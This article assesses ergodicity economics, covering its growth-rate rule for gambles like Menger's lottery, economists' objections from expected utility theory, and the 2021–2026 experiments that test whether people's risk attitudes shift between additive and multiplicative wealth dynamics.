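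### Would anyone follow the rule?

The ban on bankruptcy excludes very little. Consider a lottery whose smallest payout is $1 and whose later payouts grow as fast as Menger's. The growth rule lets a player with $100 pay any price below $101. At a price of $100, he has an even chance of being left with $1. The rule depends only on ratios, so it would also let someone with $1 million pay all of it for a ticket in a lottery 10,000 times as large, with an even chance of being left with $10,000.

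In his 2010 paper Peters defended this kind of advice by assuming that the player can repeat equivalent lotteries as often as he likes and so eventually recover his losses. But a player whose wealth has fallen from $100 to $1 would need to find someone selling the same lottery at a hundredth of the size, with a smallest payout of one cent. A year later Peters called a lottery like Menger's "a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity" and conceded that real people would be "ill-advised to take this criterion literally" in such cases. This limit is sensible, but it means that the rule provides no good reason to pay the price it sets for Menger's lottery.

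The rule also fails to rank some lotteries when one is plainly better. Suppose the player with $100 can spend it all on the lottery just described, or on another that pays ten times as much for every sequence of tosses. Both have an infinite expected growth rate, so the rule does not rank one above the other, although the second always leaves him ten times richer. A bounded utility function that keeps rising with wealth would rank the second higher.

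In their 2026 defence of growth as a goal, Peters and Adamou require the time-average growth rate to exist, which excludes both lotteries from their growth calculation. Their underlying criterion is that the chosen option should almost certainly leave the person richer than the other would after a long enough time. This criterion does select the second lottery if the same tosses decide both, because the second is then always ahead. If each lottery has its own tosses, the probability that the second is ahead never approaches one, because a huge payout in either can still change which is ahead.

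### The limits of real wealth

Peters and Gell-Mann also argue that utility doesn't need a bound, because real wealth is finite. An unbounded function of a bounded amount of money can only take finite values. For practical purposes, this rules out Menger's infinities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of his lottery with prizes of $100, $10,000, $100 million and then $10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). Nobody could pay the fourth prize, because it is more than all the wealth in the world.

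But this reply works just as well for the theory that Peters and Gell-Mann reject. Peters calculated that limiting payouts in the original lottery to about $1 billion reduces the expected payout to $15. A person who maximises expected wealth would then also refuse to pay $25, without using a logarithm or considering time. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley had already argued in *The Petersburg Paradox* (1972) that no rational person would believe the seller's promise to pay, and that the lottery therefore does not show that even valuing money by its expected amount is absurd. Varma found such practical limits uninteresting because they remove the paradox too easily.

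Even with a limit on payouts, a person following the growth rule would still accept some very risky gambles. For example, a single coin toss that multiplies a person's wealth by 101 on heads and leaves 1% of it on tails has a positive growth rate, so the person would accept it. Someone with $10,000 would end up with either $1.01 million or $100, and a real seller could pay either amount.

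## Can it replace expected utility theory?

Peters and Gell-Mann claimed that their concepts "resolve the fundamental problem of decision theory". To replace expected utility theory, the growth rule would have to handle the same choices, including one-time choices and choices that aren't about money. Economists have objected that it cannot, and that Peters and his colleagues misdescribe the theory they want to replace.

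### Does expected utility theory assume ergodicity?

In a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, Peters wrote that expected utility theory and its descendants "make an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Doctor and colleagues replied that the theory assumes nothing about processes over time. Its modern form comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s started from a person's preferences between probability distributions. They required that she can compare any two distributions, that her ranking contains no cycles, and that no outcome is so good or bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. They also required independence: if she prefers gamble A to gamble B, she prefers a coin toss between A and some third gamble C to a coin toss between B and C. Anyone who meets these requirements has a utility function u such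 that she prefers A to B exactly when

E[u(A)] > E[u(B)]

The proof doesn't assume that a gamble is repeated or that a group of people takes it. It derives the expected value from requirements on a person's preferences, without assuming she believes she will receive the average.

Expected utility theory therefore covers one-off choices, such as a patient's decision about a risky operation. Peters and Gell-Mann answered that one-off gambles are ill-conceived. For Peters and Adamou, likewise, turning a single gamble into a wealth process means choosing how the gamble repeats. But the patient will not have a long series of similar operations over which good and bad results average out. An expected utility theorist can allow for a gamble's effects on later choices by including them in the description of each outcome.

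Peters and Adamou also object that a person never experiences an expected utility. Doctor and colleagues agree but don't see this as a problem, because only one outcome will happen and anyone who decides under uncertainty has to imagine others that won't. The objection works better against Bernoulli, who treated utility as satisfaction and needed a reason to average it. Peters and Adamou compare their approach with an older version of the theory, which they attribute to Laplace and in which utility depends only on wealth. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already given expected utility a foundation that does not mention time, but their axioms do not determine which utility function a person should have. The growth argument gives people whose wealth compounds, and who want it to grow, a reason to use the logarithm.

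The blog post *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020) sides with the economists but largely blames them for the confusion, because they taught generations of students an oversimplified account of risk aversion.

### Which preferences does the growth rule require?

Peters argued that economics places "too much emphasis on psychology". In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay replied that psychology is fundamental to any general theory of decisions under uncertainty. Wanting one's wealth to grow as fast as possible is itself a preference, and people can differ about it.

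Lawson's axioms show how demanding this preference is. They apply to a person's ranking of wealth processes. Three of them resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's requirements, and a fourth says that more wealth is at least as good as less. These four leave open which function of wealth the person uses. The fifth, the ergodicity axiom, says that she prefers process x to process y exactly when

lim [f(x_t) − f(x_0)] / t > lim [f(y_t) − f(y_0)] / t

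where f is the ergodicity transformation and t goes to infinity. Nothing that happens within a limited time can affect this ranking. Suppose two savings plans grow at 3% a year, but the second starts by losing 90% of the money. Their long-run growth rates are equal, so the person must be indifferent between them, although the first plan will always leave her ten times richer.

Lawson only sketches the proof of his main theorem, and two of his axioms conflict when wealth compounds. Suppose an investor can choose among three accounts that pay 3%, 2% and 1% a year. One axiom requires her to prefer the 2% account to some split of her money between the other two. But any amount left in the 3% account will eventually make her total grow at 3%, so the ergodicity axiom requires her to prefer every such split to the 2% account. If she puts one ten-thousandth of her money in at 3% and the rest at 1%,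 she will need more than 900 years to overtake the 2% account.

Lawson also suggests how economists could bring individual attitudes back. If the ergodicity transformation is x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), a person could instead maximise the expected value of x^(1−λγ)/(1−λγ), where λ measures her caution. With λ = 1 she follows the growth rule. This would make the theory more flexible but restore the personal parameter that Peters hoped to eliminate.

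Hulme and colleagues replied to Ford and Kay that uncertainty is large in the situations their model covers, and that its predictions differ from those of expected utility theory. They took Ford and Kay to be claiming that the two theories are equivalent, though Ford and Kay's abstract calls growth-optimal approaches "necessarily always incompatible" with expected utility theory. Ford and Kay responded in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024) that Hulme and colleagues had misinterpreted their paper and that their own criticism "remains unanswered". The amount of uncertainty in the model does not affect the role of psychology, since a person can accept slower growth in return for smaller swings in her wealth without being mistaken about either.

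### Spending, and goods that have no growth rate

People also want to spend money before they die. Doctor and colleagues point out that people try to avoid large temporary falls in income and may want to spend more while raising children. A single growth rate does not capture these aims.

The economist Alexis Akira Toda turned this objection into a problem for the growth rule in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*. An investor lives through youth, middle age and retirement, which are periods 0, 1 and 2. In each period she has wealth W, receives income Y and spends C. In the first two she also chooses the share θ of her savings to put into a risky asset. Her wealth then follows

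W_(t+1) = [R_f + (R_(t+1) − R_f) θ_t] × (W_t − C_t + Y_t)

where R_f is the factor by which safe savings grow, R_(t+1) is the factor for the risky asset, and W_0 = 0. An economist who specifies her utility from spending, her income and the returns can solve for both her spending and her investments. Toda asked how the growth rule would solve it.

Suppose, for example, that a worker earns $60,000 in youth, $60,000 in middle age and nothing in retirement, and that savings earn no return. If her utility is the sum of the logarithms of her spending in the three periods, she should spend $40,000 in each. If she maximises her wealth at retirement, she should spend nothing before then and retire with $120,000. The logarithmic growth rate of her wealth from the beginning is undefined, because she starts with no wealth.

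A defender of the growth rule could treat spending as a fixed cost and use the rule only to choose investments. This is reasonable, but they would then need another theory to decide how much to spend. Peters and Adamou list discounting, the lower value that people put on later payments, among the problems their programme addresses. But comparing payments at different dates does not determine how much to spend at each date.

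Doctor and colleagues raise the further problem that some outcomes are not quantities. A patient who must choose between losing some hearing and losing some mobility can rank the two losses, but neither has a growth rate. Expected utility theory applies to such outcomes as long as the patient's preferences meet its axioms. Peters and Adamou confine their comparison to decisions about wealth, and the growth rule has no obvious extension to other decisions.

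### Is the proposal testable?

Toda's main charge was that ergodicity economics has produced few testable implications and is therefore pseudoscience. He acknowledged one exception, the choice of how much to invest in a risky asset. Let the asset have expected return μ and volatility σ, let safe savings return r, and let the investor keep a share θ of her wealth in the risky asset. If returns compound continuously, her time-average growth rate is

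r + (μ − r)θ − ½σ²θ²

which is highest when θ = (μ − r)/σ². An expected utility maximiser with relative risk aversion γ has the same objective except that γ multiplies the last term, so her best share is

θ = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Suppose shares return 7% a year on average with a volatility of 20%, and safe savings return 2%. Under the growth rule, every investor should hold 125% of her wealth in shares, borrowing the extra 25%. Under expected utility theory, this is right for an investor with γ = 1, but an investor with γ = 5 should hold only 25% in shares.

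On this problem the growth rule is easier to refute than expected utility theory, because it lacks the parameter γ, which can't be observed directly. Under the growth rule, two investors with the same beliefs and opportunities should hold the same share. If they don't, a defender of the rule has to find a difference in their circumstances, such as a secure salary or a debt.

Toda also complained in 2023 that Peters and Gell-Mann had not delivered the promised extension to wealth dynamics other than adding and compounding, although Peters and Adamou had circulated it in 2018. The extension supports a broader prediction that people's apparent utility functions should change when their wealth dynamics change. Researchers had begun to test this prediction before Toda wrote.

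### The first experiments

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in Copenhagen in which 18 people gambled in a brain scanner on two days. Each day they started with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and watched how nine images changed their wealth. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum, and on the other it multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor. The participants then made 312 choices between pairs of images, knowing that each image in the chosen pair had a 50% chance of counting. The experimenters did not show them the results, but at the end of the day applied ten of the results, picked at random, to their wealth.

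Meder and colleagues described each person's choices with the same family of functions that Lawson used, with η as the risk-aversion parameter. The growth rule predicts an η of 0 (linear utility) on the additive day and 1 (logarithmic utility) on the multiplicative day. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, respectively, and the average increase per person was 1.001, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17.

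The raw choices fit the growth rule less well. In each session, linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles in 25 choices. On the multiplicative day, participants chose the gamble favoured by logarithmic utility 72% of the time, which is consistent with the growth rule. On the additive day, they chose it 49% of the time, though the rule predicts well under half.

Doctor and colleagues criticised an early version of the study, arguing that compounding is harder to judge than addition, so participants may have been more cautious on the multiplicative day because they were less sure of the odds. They also argued that the limits on payouts meant the gambles were not purely additive or multiplicative. Meder and colleagues noted that they had discarded mostly upward paths on the multiplicative day and mostly downward paths on the additive day to keep wealth between 0 and 5,000 kroner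 in the learning phase. They claimed only that some people can choose in this way under certain laboratory conditions.

In an online experiment reported in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022), 81 economics students in Brussels saw the actual numbers and made 80 choices, half additive and half multiplicative. Apart from ten simple checks, the two bets in each choice had the same expected value but different spreads. The two bets therefore had the same growth rate in the additive half, while the safer bet always grew faster in the multiplicative half. Some students saw a clock counting up beside each choice, but it had no effect on their results.

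The clock made no difference to additive choices, but in the multiplicative half the students who saw it chose the safer bet more often (p = 0.00007). Vanhoyweghen and colleagues concluded that intuition favours long-run growth. But they only compared students with and without a clock within each half, because they thought risk was hard to compare between the halves, so their test doesn't show that people become more cautious when gains start to compound. Cash prizes for the six highest totals may also have encouraged risk-taking. If the conclusion is right, the students without a clock moved away from the growth rule, possibly because their courses had taught them to use expected values.

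### The 2026 experiment

*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026), which Peters co-authored, is a larger follow-up to the 2021 Copenhagen study. The researchers preregistered the design and analysis, recruited 68 people in Copenhagen without quantitative training, and analysed the results of 58. Most of the others had not learned the images well enough.

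Each person completed an additive and a multiplicative session in random order, with a break of at least ten minutes between them. In both sessions they started with 1,000 points, learned the effects of nine images and then made 160 choices between fifty-fifty gambles. Every result changed their wealth immediately, and the screen showed their wealth throughout. Payouts were proportional to final points, averaged 500 kroner (about $75) and could reach 5,000 kroner.

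| Session | Growth rule's prediction for η | Group estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.099 | −0.075 to 0.271 |
| Multiplicative | 1 | 1.062 | 0.655 to 1.463 |

The estimated η was higher in the multiplicative session for all 58 participants, and the average increase was almost six times the standard deviation of the individual increases. The statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group's, so it probably makes people look more alike than they are. Personal differences still remained, and people who were more cautious in one session tended to be more cautious in the other (correlation 0.44). Skjold and colleagues conclude that dynamics had the larger influence in their experiment, but that a complete theory needs both dynamics and personal traits.

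The new design addresses several criticisms of the 2021 study. Participants could see their wealth, all their choices counted, and the experimenters no longer discarded paths in the learning phase. But they still intervened during the choices to keep wealth within a useful range. Participants were also equally good in both sessions at picking the better of two images. But this test requires only that they know how the images ranked, so it doesn't show that they judged compounding gambles as confidently as additive ones.

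The experiment also doesn't resolve Doctor and colleagues' objection about which outcomes matter. Skjold and colleagues tested a version of expected utility theory in which each person applies one fixed utility function to current wealth in every round. But participants kept only the final payout, so an economist would apply the utility function to that payout.

Suppose a player has 1,000 points and values her final total by its logarithm. She is offered a coin toss that adds 500 points or subtracts 400, and later rounds will add another 9,000 whatever happens. She will finish with 10,500 or 9,600 if she accepts and 10,000 if she refuses. Accepting gives a higher average logarithm, so she should accept. Now suppose the toss multiplies her points by 1.5 or 0.6, which has the same immediate results, but later rounds multiply her points by ten. She will finish with 15,000 or 6,000 if she accepts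 and 10,000 if she refuses, so she should refuse. Her utility function is the same in both cases, but an experimenter who looked only at her current points would conclude that it had changed.

If this explanation is right, participants should become more cautious towards the end of the additive session, when fewer points are still to come. Skjold and colleagues found the same difference between sessions in both the first and second halves of the choices, which is some evidence against the explanation, but they did not test a model based on final payouts. Their results are harder to reconcile with the assumption that participants treat the payout as a small addition to their savings. Such participants should be nearly risk-neutral in both sessions, unless the limit on payouts discourages them from aiming for very high totals.

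The choice of images allows an even simpler explanation. Meder and colleagues spaced the effects of their nine images evenly on a linear scale for the additive session and evenly on a logarithmic scale for the multiplicative session. Skjold and colleagues used a similar spacing. Suppose a participant learns only the order of the images, scores them from 1 to 9 and picks the pair with the higher total. In the additive session, adding scores is almost the same as adding gains, so she appears to have linear utility. In the multiplicative session, it is almost the same as adding logarithms, so she appears to have logarithmic utility. She would nearly match both of the growth rule's predictions without knowing whether her gains add up or compound. Skjold and colleagues ruled out some simple habits, such as repeating a choice that had just paid off, but this method does not depend on recent results.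 An experiment could test for it by using the same uneven spacing of gains and losses, as a share of starting wealth, in both sessions.
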